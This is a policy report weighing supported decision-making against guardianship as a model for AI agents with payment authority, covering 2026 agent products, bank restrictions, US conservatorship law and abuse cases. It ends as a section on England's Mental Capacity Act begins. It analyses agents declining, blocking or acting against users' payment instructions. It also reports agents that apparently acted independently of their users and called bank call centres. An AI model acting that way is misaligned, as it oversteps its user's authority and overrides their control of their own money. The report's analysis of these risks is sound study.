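# Supported decision-making as a model for AI agents with authority over users' finances

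## AI agents with access to money, and what it means to override a user

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user. Some of those tasks now involve the user's money, such as reading balances, buying goods, placing trades and paying bills. Simpler programs have done parts of this for years. A trading bot, for instance, buys or sells when the market meets conditions that a person set beforehand. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research group FinRegLab, describes newer systems that start from a broad goal, work out the steps and carry them out, potentially with little human involvement once they begin. In a 2026 TD Bank survey, cited in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, 55% of Americans said they use AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. Much of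 that use is probably advice and budgeting, with no payment involved.

An AI agent that can make payments can also refuse, delay or block them, and occasionally the user would be better off if it did. When may it do this with the user's own money? Courts and legislatures have long faced a similar question about adults whose ability to manage money is in doubt. Under guardianship, a court gives someone else the power to make the person's decisions, while supported decision-making gives the person help and leaves the decisions to them. Before asking whether supported decision-making suits AI agents, we need to specify what an agent can do to a payment.

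### One instruction, eight responses

Suppose a user named Ruth tells her AI agent to send $9,000 from her savings to Harlow Roofing today. The agent can read her accounts and email. Her savings account holds $10,400, she has never paid this company before, and the bank details came in an email this morning. These facts don't establish whether the payment is legitimate. Roofers do ask new customers for deposits, but fraudsters also copy roofers' letterheads.

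Besides simply paying, the agent has eight possible responses, here in order of force:

1. Explain. The agent sets out what the payment will do (it leaves $1,400, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse) and then pays.
2. Warn. It adds its grounds for concern, the new payee and the emailed bank details, and suggests that Ruth ring the roofer on a number she has found for herself.
3. Ask for confirmation. No money moves until Ruth answers yes.
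4. Delay. The agent postpones the payment until tomorrow morning, and pays then unless Ruth has changed her mind.
5. Tell a chosen contact. The agent sends a message to Ruth's sister, whom Ruth named in advance for this purpose.
6. Decline. The agent does not send the money and tells Ruth so. She can still send it through her bank's app or at a branch.
7. Block every route. The agent stops the payment and closes the other ways of making it, for example by having the account frozen or changing the login.
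8. Act against the instruction. The agent puts the $9,000 into a fixed-term deposit, or cancels the roofing contract in Ruth's name.

The ranking orders the responses by how much control over the outcome each takes from Ruth, and a different criterion would change the order. Messaging her sister doesn't stop the payment, but it tells someone else about Ruth's finances, and many people would rather wait a day than have that disclosed. Even a warning, at the mild end of the ranking, can stop a payment as surely as freezing the account if the agent words it alarmingly enough.

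In this report, an agent *declines* an instruction when it leaves the instruction undone but the user can still carry it out another way. An agent or a bank *delays* a transaction when it postpones it for a set time. An agent *overrides* a user when it stops the user's current instruction from taking effect by any route, or acts against it. Blocking is therefore a form of override, and so is moving Ruth's money into a deposit she did not ask for. If Ruth told the agent last year to stop her from ever making a payment like this one, an agent that blocks the payment today still overrides her current instruction. Her earlier instruction may justify the override, but that requires a separate argument.

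### When declining amounts to blocking

Whether an agent's refusal to make a payment is a decline or a block depends on the user's circumstances, which the agent may know poorly. If Ruth can open her bank's app and pay the roofer in two minutes, the refusal is only a decline. For that to be true, another way to pay must exist, and she must know about it and be able to manage it in the time she has. But if Ruth is eighty-one, stopped using the app when the agent took over her bills, gives up on telephone menus, and lives in a town where the bank's branch has closed, the same refusal prevents her from paying him.

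The timing of a refusal can also leave a user with no other way to pay. If the roofer's price expires at midnight and the agent refuses at 11:55 p.m., Ruth has no alternative in practice. Silence can have the same effect, because if the agent drops the payment without telling her, she will believe it went through and have no reason to look for another way to make it. To decline a payment rather than override the user, an agent therefore has to tell the user at once and explain how else to pay.

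The effect of a delay also depends on who imposes it. If only the agent waits, Ruth can still log in and pay immediately. But if her bank holds the transfer, as some laws now permit, she is blocked until the hold ends, whichever app she uses.

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an example of a clean decline. It could browse the web and buy things. According to Quick and colleagues, it needed the user's approval for a purchase, and OpenAI trained it to refuse certain high-risk tasks altogether, including bank transfers. The refusal applied to everyone, so it implied no judgement about any particular user. Practically everyone could still send a bank transfer another way, because few people had yet come to rely on an agent for their banking.

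That last condition may not hold for long. Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consulting firm Capco, told American Banker that customers may come to open their AI agent by default instead of their bank's app. She worried that banks would lose touch with their customers. For users who form this habit, the agent's declines would also become blocks, even though no one had decided to give the agent more power.

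### How an agent gets authority over money

What an agent can do to Ruth's payment depends on the access she has given it. Five arrangements are common, and they give the agent very different amounts of power.

The crudest arrangement is a shared password. Ruth gives the agent her username and password, the agent logs in to the bank's website, and the bank's systems record the visit as Ruth's. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports conference remarks by Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, who had recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's own systems would flag their activity as coming from anyone but him. An agent with a password can do whatever the login permits, which includes making payments and, on many sites, adding payees or changing the contact details and the password itself.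 Of the five arrangements, this one most readily gives an agent the means to block every route.

A read-only data link gives an agent far less control. Companies such as Plaid, a US firm that connects apps to bank accounts, provide the link between the agent and the bank. Ruth picks her bank from a list, logs in on the bank's own page and ticks the accounts she wants to share. The bank then issues a digital key that lets the connecting company fetch balances and transactions without Ruth's password. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, a customer who selects "Connect" authorises the bank to share information with an unaffiliated company. The terms set out what that company may use the information for and how the customer can end the service. An agent with this access can warn Ruth about the roofer, but it cannot pay him or stop her from paying him.

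A signed payment mandate is meant to record what the user has authorised. It is a digital statement with a cryptographic signature, which lets a merchant or payment company check that nobody has altered it. Google announced one design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. If Ruth is present, the agent assembles the purchase and she signs for those items at that price. If she will be away, she signs a statement beforehand of what she wants, with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy within them. The agent can decline to buy by leaving a mandate unused, but the mandate gives it no control over Ruth's other ways of paying.

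Card networks have their own method, in which the user enrols a card and the network issues a substitute number, called a token, for the agent to use. When the agent presents the token at a checkout, the network matches it to the real card, and the issuing bank approves or rejects the charge. Visa has partnered with OpenAI so that agents can make tokenised payments from within OpenAI's models, and Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines goes further by letting software buy from other software. In American Banker's example, a small business owner's agent buys a web domain and pays for hosting within a budget.

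The last arrangement gives the agent access to only part of the user's money. The US brokerage Robinhood introduced agentic trading and an agentic credit card in May 2026. Its agentic accounts keep the agent's money separate from the rest, let the customer set hard spending limits, and include a one-tap button that shuts the agent off. If Ruth puts $500 into such an account, the agent can lose at most $500, but it also can't protect the $9,000 in her savings. All five arrangements involve this trade-off, because the access an agent needs to protect Ruth from a bad payment is also enough to ruin her financially.

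Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant and shared the panel with Ward, said that a bank needs to confirm that the right human is behind the request, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant for the agent to do what it did. Tokens and mandates help with the first three, but the fourth is harder to confirm. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may be able to see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A mandate can record part of what Ruth authorised if she wrote down what she wanted precisely enough.

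### Products and restrictions in late 2026

The best-known consumer agent with access to money is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. Through Plaid, Muse can read a user's balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. It can also buy things, and according to Meta (2026) it checks with the user before a purchase, then pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number. Muse uses stored passwords without seeing them, and users can withdraw its access to a service at any time. Hiding the passwords guards against leaks but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in.

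Meta addresses this with a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. Meta presents this as a check on Muse, but does not say what happens if the Sentinel withholds approval for a purchase the user has already confirmed. In that case, the Sentinel would be overriding the user as well as Muse.

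Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers could analyse their portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades by typing requests. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports for Fortune that customers had to approve the trades and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let customers use an agent of their choice to trade and pay. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

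Approval steps, spending limits and off switches guard against an agent that does more than its user asked. The published descriptions of these products mention almost no safeguards against an agent that does less. They do not mention a right to reasons for a refusal, a time limit on it or a way to complain about it. Perhaps the need has not yet arisen, since most of these users can still use an ordinary app instead.

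The large US banks have moved to keep outside agents away from their customers' money. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because of the risk to clients and to the bank: "You don't want rogue agents." The bank told Hong that it blocks third-party agents it detects using customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers have authorised through open banking providers, the companies that run read-only links. Citi also bars outside agents from logging in or carrying out transactions, but permits limited read-only sharing. Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and that a human should approve money leaving an account, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America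 restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. By 19 October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that tried to use customers' logins, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

Banks most often cite security, but they also have a financial reason to keep outside agents out. Albu describes lenders telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, while an agent could move the cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. These figures come from a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who also warned that losing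 such cheap deposits could hurt lending. The banks therefore have a financial stake in how hard it is for customers to move their money, though this doesn't make the security concern insincere. In the terms set out above, a ban on outside agents is a decline, because the customer can still log in and make the same transfer by hand. For someone who relies on an agent because they can't manage the website, it is closer to a block.

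The most worrying report came a few days later, on 22 October, when Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. Customers had mostly shared their passwords willingly, which breaks most banks' rules. But people familiar with the matter also told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. If so, some agents have already done something at the far end of the list, with no protective purpose to excuse it.

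The evidence is thin, though. Mills cites anonymous sources, gives no count of cases and describes no single transaction. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but other banks may have. It is also hard to know what any bank could have observed, because Mills's sources said that many banks broadly cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. If an agent emptied Ruth's savings account, the bank would see much the same activity whether or not she had asked for it.

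Banks have since dealt with that uncertainty by contract. Collins (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, that banks were telling customers they would bear the loss if their agent made a mistake or was hacked. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect four days later. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, states that requests made through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" and that the bank may restrict or block certain tools. Colliander (2026) noted in *Bankerna*, on the Swedish business site Realtid, that several of the largest US banks had tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

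Under these terms, if an agent moved Ruth's $9,000 somewhere she had told it not to, Wells Fargo could treat the move as Ruth's own request. The contract has no category for an agent that acts against its user. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December, regulators were reportedly examining how banks' policies assign liability for agents and whether those policies are fair.

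Better identification may reduce some of the confusion. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard called Poppy, under which a personal agent would identify itself to a company and get the customer's permission before acting. That would help a bank tell Ruth's agent from a thief's, but the bank and the agent would still have to decide what to do when Ruth gives a clear instruction that looks like a mistake.

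### The legal vocabulary

The law has words for most of this when a human being stands where the agent does.

*Legal capacity* is the standing to hold rights and the power to exercise them through acts the law recognises, such as contracts and payments. Because Ruth has it, her agreement with the roofer is binding and the decision to transfer her money is hers. If someone without legal capacity signed the same contract, it might have no legal effect.

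*Mental capacity* is a person's ability to make a given decision at a given time. Ruth might be able to decide about a roofing deposit but unable to weigh up a reverse mortgage, or she might be clear in the morning and confused by evening. Legal capacity, by contrast, is a status that the law grants or withholds, and people disagree sharply about whether someone who loses mental capacity should ever lose legal capacity as a result.

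In *guardianship*, a court gives someone else the authority to make an adult's decisions. Depending on the order, this may cover medical care, where the adult lives, money, or all of these. Guardianship is the main example of substitute decision-making, any arrangement in which one person's decision replaces another's.

In many US states, *conservatorship* means guardianship over money and property. (In California it also covers personal care.) A conservator may refuse the roofer, keep Ruth from using the account and move her savings somewhere safer under a court order, which no AI agent has.

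In *supported decision-making*, a person keeps their legal capacity and makes their own decisions, with help from supporters they choose. A supporter helps the person understand, weigh, communicate or carry out a decision, but doesn't make it for them. For example, Ruth's sister might go through the roofer's estimate with her and sit beside her while she rings to check the bank details. If Ruth still wants to pay after that, the payment goes ahead.

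## Guardianship and conservatorship, and how they are abused

A conservator who controls Ruth's savings has much the same power as an AI agent that can block every route to a payment. A US court must follow a long procedure before it gives anyone that power, and lawmakers designed most of the steps either to keep the conservator honest or to keep people like Ruth out of conservatorship.

State law governs the procedure, so it varies. The main recent model is the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017, written by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for US states to adopt. In its summary of the act, the Uniform Law Commission (2017) counted nineteen states that had adopted some version of its guardianship law, which dates to 1969. Maine had enacted the 2017 text by 2019, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill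 Report*. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a bill to adopt the act in Hawaii, sets out the whole procedure with some local changes.

### From petition to hearing

Suppose Ruth's son finds out about the $9,000 payment and several like it, and petitions the court to make him her conservator. Anyone with an interest in her finances or welfare could do the same, including someone who would lose out if she managed her money badly, so a creditor might qualify. The son has to explain why Ruth needs a conservator, which milder measures he has considered, and why they wouldn't be enough. If he wants control of all her property, he has to explain why control of part of it wouldn't be enough. He must also list the people around her, including anyone who has regularly helped her make decisions in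 the past six months.

Ruth still controls her money after the petition is filed, and could pay the roofer that afternoon. But if the court thinks her money is in danger, it can act before the full hearing. It can order someone to preserve her property and spend it on her support, or appoint an emergency conservator for up to sixty days, renewable once. To appoint one, the judge must find that doing so would probably prevent substantial and irreparable harm, that nobody else seems able and willing to act, and that there is reason to believe the ordinary grounds for a conservatorship exist. Ruth normally gets notice beforehand and has a lawyer. If the harm would occur before a hearing could take place, the judge may appoint someone without telling her, but she must then get notice within forty-eight hours and a hearing within five days. She can therefore lose control of whatever the order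 covers before anyone has proved that she can't manage it.

In an ordinary case, someone hands Ruth the petition in person, along with a plain-language notice, in at least 16-point type, of her right to attend the hearing and have a lawyer. She can't waive the notice, and the court can't appoint a conservator if she never received it.

The court then usually sends an examiner, who interviews Ruth and her son, asks what she thinks of the plan and checks whether a less restrictive arrangement would work. The judge also orders a professional evaluation if Ruth asks for one or if the court needs more information. A doctor, psychologist or social worker with no stake in the result assesses what she can and cannot do with money. Ruth can refuse to take part in the evaluation.

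Under the Hawaii bill, Ruth gets a court-appointed lawyer if she asks for one, if the examiner recommends it, or if the judge thinks she needs one. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (2017), the uniform act also offers states a stricter option, under which the court appoints a lawyer in every case as soon as someone files a petition, whatever the person's wealth. Under either option, the lawyer must argue for what Ruth wants, as far as that can be determined, even if the lawyer agrees with her son.

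Ruth can end up paying for much of this, including the lawyers on both sides of the dispute over whether she can handle money. Her own lawyer's fees come out of her property unless someone else pays them. The fees of her son's lawyer also come out of her property if the case ends in an order that benefits her.

At the hearing, Ruth can call witnesses, question the evaluator and demand a jury. The hearing can't go ahead without her unless she has repeatedly refused to come or has no practicable way to take part. To appoint her son, the judge needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases, on three points:

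1. Ruth cannot manage her property because she has trouble taking in and weighing information, or making or communicating decisions, even with support. (Being missing or detained also counts.)
2. She needs a conservator to prevent harm or a serious loss of property, or to free up money for her care or for people she supports.
3. Nothing less restrictive would meet her needs.

A bad payment is therefore not enough reason to take away Ruth's control of her accounts. She could lose the whole $9,000 to a fraudster and still keep control if she understood the risk and took it anyway. Testing whether she understood it is a separate, difficult problem.

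The third requirement is the *least-restrictive-alternative* rule. The act's alternatives include supported decision-making, powers of attorney and "appropriate technological assistance". In 2017 the drafters probably had automatic bill payments and spending alerts in mind, but the wording also seems to fit an AI agent that explained each payment to Ruth and warned her about the doubtful ones. If that help was enough for her to manage, her son would have no case.

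### What the order takes away

The judge may give the conservator only the powers that Ruth's demonstrated limitations require. A *limited* conservatorship covers only the powers or property named in the order. To order a *full* conservatorship, which grants every power the act allows, the judge must explain in writing why a limited one would not be enough.

Under a full order, Ruth can no longer transfer or give away the property it covers, including her savings. If the court has removed her right to make contracts, a contract she signs afterwards is void against her but still binds the other side, so she could hold Harlow Roofing to the job even though it couldn't make her pay. This protects her from bad deals but also gives honest traders a good reason not to deal with her. If the order covered only her savings account, she would still control her pension and checking account and could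 pay the roofer from them.

On the same evidence, the court can also make a *protective arrangement* without appointing anyone. This is an order for a single transaction, such as cancelling the roofing contract or selling a piece of land. When the transaction is finished, nobody has continuing power over Ruth.

A conservator must next get a *bond* from an insurer, which promises to repay the money if the conservator steals it and can't. The bond is usually for the value of the property plus a year's income, minus anything the conservator can't sell or spend without the court's permission. With savings of $10,400 and, say, a pension of $24,000 a year, Ruth's conservator would need a bond of $34,400. Her house wouldn't count if selling it required a court order. Judges may waive the bond for a relative, but not for a paid professional. Trust companies are exempt.

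Within sixty days of the appointment, the conservator files a sworn inventory of everything Ruth owns and a plan for managing it. The plan includes a budget, the fees the conservator expects to charge, and ways to involve Ruth in decisions and help her regain control. Ruth and the relatives the court has named can object to the plan.

### How a conservator is supposed to decide

The conservator may invest, pay bills, borrow, and buy or sell most kinds of property without asking the judge. The conservator needs the judge's specific approval to make gifts of more than trivial value, sell Ruth's home, or change her will or insurance beneficiaries.

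The 2017 act requires the conservator to make the decision Ruth would make if she were able. Lawyers call this *substituted judgment*. The conservator has to work out her likely choice from what she has said, valued and done, including what she says now. If Ruth has given her church $50 a month for thirty years, the conservator should normally keep paying it, even if the money would earn interest in a bank. If she has always looked after her house, the conservator should probably have the roof repaired, but should first check whether Harlow Roofing is a real business.

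There are two exceptions, in which the conservator decides according to Ruth's best interests instead. The first is when the conservator can't reasonably discover what she would choose. The second is when her choice would use up what she needs to maintain her well-being and way of life, or would otherwise harm her unreasonably. Because "unreasonably" is open to interpretation, a cautious conservator could refuse almost anything, while an easygoing one might let Ruth give most of her savings to a grandson.

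The act is a real advance on asking only what would be good for Ruth, but the conservator still decides. She has a right to take part in decisions as far as is feasible, which is weaker than a right to have her own decisions carried out. Outside the states that follow the act, conservators may get even less direction. Most guardianship laws and court orders give only general help on how to decide, according to *Adult Guardianship*, a policy statement from AARP, the US organisation for older people.

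### Accounts, fees and getting out

Every year the conservator reports to the court on the money received and spent, the services Ruth received, and any business ties with the people who got her money. The court must review the report, decide whether the conservatorship should continue, and check the fees. The conservator is entitled to reasonable pay from Ruth's property, which gives a professional a reason to find more work.

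Court approval also protects the conservator. A judge's approval of a report creates a presumption that the report is accurate about whatever it adequately disclosed, and approval after notice and a hearing can settle the conservator's liability for those matters. If the judge approves a bad payment without looking closely, Ruth may find it harder to recover the money than if nobody had reviewed the payment.

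A conservatorship otherwise lasts until Ruth dies or a court ends it. She can petition to get her rights back, and even a letter to the court can lead to a hearing if it gives good enough reasons. Once she offers evidence that, if believed, would justify ending the conservatorship, the court must end it unless someone proves that the original grounds still exist. She can choose her own lawyer, and the court must appoint one if she has none. A conservator who learns that Ruth has recovered must tell the court immediately. If she wins, she gets back her property and the right to spend it.

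In principle, this gives Ruth a good chance of getting out. But she has to know that she can ask, and somebody else controls the money she would spend on a lawyer. The court may also refuse another hearing if she made much the same request in the previous six months.

### Powers of attorney and representative payees

Many people who need help with money never go to a guardianship court. In a *power of attorney*, a person names someone to manage money or property for them. Lawyers call the person named the agent, a term unrelated to AI agents. The Department of Justice's *Guardianship*, a guide to less restrictive options, explains that most powers of attorney are durable, meaning they continue after the person who made them can no longer manage money. But Ruth has to sign the document while she still understands it. If a court later appoints a conservator, under the 2017 act the conservator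 can't revoke the power of attorney, and the agent's decisions take priority unless the court orders otherwise.

The Social Security Administration, the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, appoints a *representative payee* when it decides that a beneficiary can't manage those benefits. The payee receives the money and must spend it on the person's current needs, but has no authority over anything else the person owns.

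| Arrangement | Who sets it up | What it covers | What Ruth can still do herself | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conservatorship | A court | All her property | Very little without the conservator | Yearly report to the court |
| Limited conservatorship | A court | The property or powers in the order | Manage everything else | Yearly report to the court |
| Protective arrangement | A court | One transaction or problem | Anything the order leaves alone | None after the task ends, as a rule |
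| Power of attorney | Ruth | Whatever the document lists | Everything, including revoke it while she has capacity | Usually none |
| Representative payee | Social Security | Benefit payments only | Manage all her other money | Records, and in some cases a yearly report |

A power of attorney leaves Ruth with the most freedom, but it also makes theft easiest, because nobody routinely checks the accounts. Conservatorship adds a bond, an inventory and oversight by a judge, but its record gives reason to doubt that it would keep her money safer.

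### What investigators found

The best-known investigation is *Guardianships* (2010), by the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress. The office collected hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation by guardians, dating from 1990 to 2010, from 45 states and the District of Columbia. It then examined 20 closed cases in which a court or agency had found the guardian guilty or liable. Those guardians had stolen or improperly obtained about $5.4 million from 158 people, many of them elderly.

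The losses averaged about $34,000 a victim but were very uneven. A Colorado accountant took $2 million from a 101-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, put half of it into his own company and bought an athletic club. Her family mortgaged her house to pay for her nursing home. By June 2010, the accountant had paid $4,366 of the more than $2.5 million a court had ordered him to repay.

In six of the twenty cases, courts failed to screen the guardian properly. A Missouri man with a conviction for armed robbery gained control of the affairs of an 87-year-old with Alzheimer's disease and embezzled more than $640,000, spending some of it on a Hummer and exotic dancers. In twelve cases, courts failed to supervise guardians after appointing them. In eleven, courts and federal agencies didn't share what they knew, so a guardian under suspicion in one place could keep collecting benefits from another.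 One guardian in the District of Columbia remained a victim's representative payee for four years after the court learned of thefts by the guardian's secretary. Insurers repaid most of the $97,000 that the court ordered in that case, so the bond worked at least in part.

GAO's investigators also tested how states screen guardians. They invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number, and applied for certification in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. The applicants were certified or met the certification requirements in all four states. The investigators had picked states without fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so the test was easier to pass than it would have been elsewhere.

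These figures don't show how common abuse is, because the investigators looked for cases with professional guardians, many victims or large losses. GAO warned against projecting the results to guardians in general. Its follow-up, *Elder Abuse* (2016), concluded that the national extent of abuse by guardians was unknown, because officials could not supply reliable numbers of guardians, of older people under guardianship, or of cases of abuse. The follow-up described eight more closed cases, of which six involved professional guardians or their assistant and two involved relatives, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Study Confirms Advisor Concern for Client Elder Abuse*. Eight hand-picked cases can't show which kind of guardian is safer.

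The data have not improved much. A 2024 brief from the legal advocacy group Justice in Aging, cited by AARP, found that even the number of people under guardianship was largely unknown. Courts lack money for record-keeping, use incompatible systems and have no standard way to count, so nobody can give a rate of abuse. Detected cases are probably an undercount, because many victims can't read their own bank statements and the guardian who would normally check them is the one stealing.

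### Five safeguards that failed

Individual cases can still show where the procedure breaks down. The failures are worth considering separately because an AI agent with power over a user's money would need some equivalent of each safeguard.

**Notice.** Rachel Aviv reported in the New Yorker in 2017 that April Parks, a professional guardian in Clark County, Nevada, used emergency petitions to get control of older people who first learned of the case when she came to move them out of their homes. By then she had a court order giving her control of their money. Parks later pleaded guilty to exploitation, theft and perjury, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to between 16 and 40 years in prison. Courts do face real emergencies, and advance warning can give a thief time to empty an account. But if a court accepts one person's word that there is an emergency, orders without advance notice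 can become routine, which is why the 2017 act's forty-eight-hour and five-day limits are so important.

Britney Spears's conservatorship suggests why independent counsel matters. She was under a conservatorship in Los Angeles from February 2008 to November 2021. Near the start, the court decided that she wasn't capable of choosing her own lawyer and appointed one for her. Over the next thirteen years, she released albums and performed for months at a time in Las Vegas while her father and others controlled her earnings. In June 2021, she told the judge she had not known that she could petition to end the arrangement. The court let her hire a lawyer of her choice that July, suspended her father in September and ended the conservatorship on 12 November, four months after she changed lawyers. Her father denied wrongdoing. The new lawyer may not have been the only cause, since the case was also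 drawing enormous public attention by then.

**Conflict of interest.** A licensed fiduciary (a professional who manages other people's money) in California served as conservator for older people in Ventura County. She hired her husband as her lawyer and his company, Townsgate In-Home Services, to care for her clients, at the clients' expense. *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company*, an investigation by the news organisation CalMatters, traced about $3 million to the couple from six cases between 2019 and 2025, of which $2.7 million went to the care company.

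The couple often disclosed their connection, and the judge approved the payments even though court rules and the profession's code generally prohibit such arrangements. According to court records cited by CalMatters, when clients could no longer afford or use home care, she moved them to cheaper facilities and sold their homes, again with the court's approval. Weeks after the story appeared in 2026, a new judge found that she had broken court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her lawyer. CalMatters' *Judge begins to unwind conflicts in Ventura County conservatorship cases* reports that he barred her from hiring her husband or Townsgate again and blocked her husband's legal fees in those cases.

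The uniform act might not have helped. It lets a court undo a deal between a conservator and the conservator's spouse, but not if a judge authorised the deal after notice. Disclosure helps only if the person who receives it is willing to reject the deal. AI agents could raise the same problem. Banks profit from deposits that pay no interest, so a bank's own AI assistant would have a conflict of interest whenever a customer asked where to keep their savings.

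In another of GAO's examples, a Colorado conservator filed no interim reports for three years. When the family complained, the court's examiners said they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with it. The same weakness in auditing may have persisted in Los Angeles, where California's attorney general accuses a fiduciary of making $1.3 million in unauthorised payments from one client's accounts. According to court filings cited in CalMatters' *The state says he stole millions from California seniors*, the lawyer for a relative suing over an inheritance discovered that money was missing. The attorney general also alleges that the fiduciary opened a second set of accounts for another estate. These are still allegations, but CalMatters' *State prosecutors say an LA fiduciary stole millions from seniors* (2026) found that officials had abandoned or ignored many of the safeguards against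 this kind of abuse.

An AI agent could record every payment and the reason for it. This would be a much better account than most courts receive, but someone independent would still have to read it.

Spears had no practical way to leave her conservatorship because she didn't know she could petition to end it. Regulators can also be slow to act. California created its Professional Fiduciaries Bureau twenty years ago, after the Los Angeles Times exposed self-dealing that judges had failed to stop. CalMatters reports that the bureau began receiving complaints about one fiduciary within months of licensing her in 2011. Police eventually arrested her on charges of stealing $2.5 million from clients. Even then, according to CalMatters, she kept total control of one man's finances for nearly ten more months, until she resigned. His money was in a trust, not a conservatorship, but his position was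 much the same, because someone else controlled his money and neither a complaint to the bureau nor her arrest was enough to end that control.

All five safeguards depend on someone outside the arrangement having the time, information and independence to step in, even when the person appointed is a relative. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted a Maryland woman who, with her father, had been co-guardian and co-conservator of an elderly relative in a nursing home. The two had taken more than $21,000 of the relative's Social Security benefits and over $100,000 from her bank accounts, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026). The daughter spent her share on jewellery, designer shoes and football tickets.

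### The case for keeping guardianship

Many thieves take people's money without a court order, so these abuses do not show that people would be safer without guardians. In 2025 a judge sentenced a California investment adviser to 121 months in prison for stealing about $2.25 million from elderly clients, some of whom were receiving end-of-life care. She had gained control of their assets and sold their investments without their knowledge, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Santa Barbara County Investment Advisor Sentenced to Over 10 Years in Prison*. A Baltimore woman pleaded guilty to stealing $70,000 from her 91-year-old godmother and taking over the godmother's home, as CBS News' *Baltimore woman pleads guilty to stealing $70,000 and taking over home* reports. An honest conservator who checked the accounts might have stopped either of them early. AARP believes that most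 guardians do their job properly, which is plausible, but nobody has the data to test it.

The better argument for guardianship concerns people who can't direct anyone. Suppose Ruth has a severe stroke and can no longer communicate. She never signed a power of attorney, her nursing home needs paying, and her bank won't release money to her son. Somebody has to decide, and it is hard to see how helping Ruth make her own decisions would get the bill paid. Some disability-rights advocates want to abolish guardianship, and they find this case the hardest to answer. Even here, a court might only need to authorise the payments.

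The 2017 act also lets courts protect people who can make decisions but are being cheated, an option I think both sides underrate. A court can bar a particular person from Ruth's property if there is clear and convincing evidence that the person used fraud, coercion or deception to cause or attempt financial harm, and still poses a serious risk. The court doesn't have to find that Ruth is unable to manage her money, and she keeps control of her accounts. The order works best against someone the court can find, such as a nephew or a carer. If "Harlow Roofing" is a stranger abroad with a copied letterhead, the court can reach only Ruth and has nobody to serve the order on.

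## Testing whether a person can make a financial decision

Before appointing a conservator for Ruth, a judge has to find that she can't manage her property. Nobody can observe that directly, so somebody has to choose what counts as evidence. The Law Commission for England and Wales, which advises on law reform, described three approaches in its 1995 report *Mental Incapacity*: judging a person by status, by outcome or by function.

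The *status* approach goes by a category the person belongs to, usually a diagnosis. If Ruth has dementia, she is presumed unable to make financial decisions, and no one needs to ask her anything. This is quick and easy, but it misjudges many people. The review *Let Us Talk Money* describes a Hong Kong study in which psychiatrists interviewed older people without knowing their diagnoses and judged whether each could make everyday money decisions, such as paying bills. They judged 48 of the 90 people with mild Alzheimer's disease (53.3%) competent. If the psychiatrists were right, a rule based on diagnosis would have wrongly stopped those 48 people from paying their own bills.

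The *outcome* approach judges competence by the choice itself. On this view, sending $9,000 to an unfamiliar company based on an emailed account number is foolish, so whoever does it can't be competent. An AI agent could apply this approach more easily than the others, because its records consist largely of what people chose. The Law Commission objected that the approach penalises individuality. Competent people buy lottery tickets, give more than they can spare to their church and lend money to nephews who never repay it, but an outcome test would label those whose tastes differ most from the assessor's as incompetent.

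The *functional* approach assesses how the person reaches the decision, whatever the decision is. In Ruth's case, the test is whether she can follow what the payment involves and think it through. Most modern capacity laws use this approach, although the UN committee that monitors the disability convention rejects it along with the other two.

### England's Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, is probably the clearest law that uses a functional test of capacity, and its first three sections contain the whole test.

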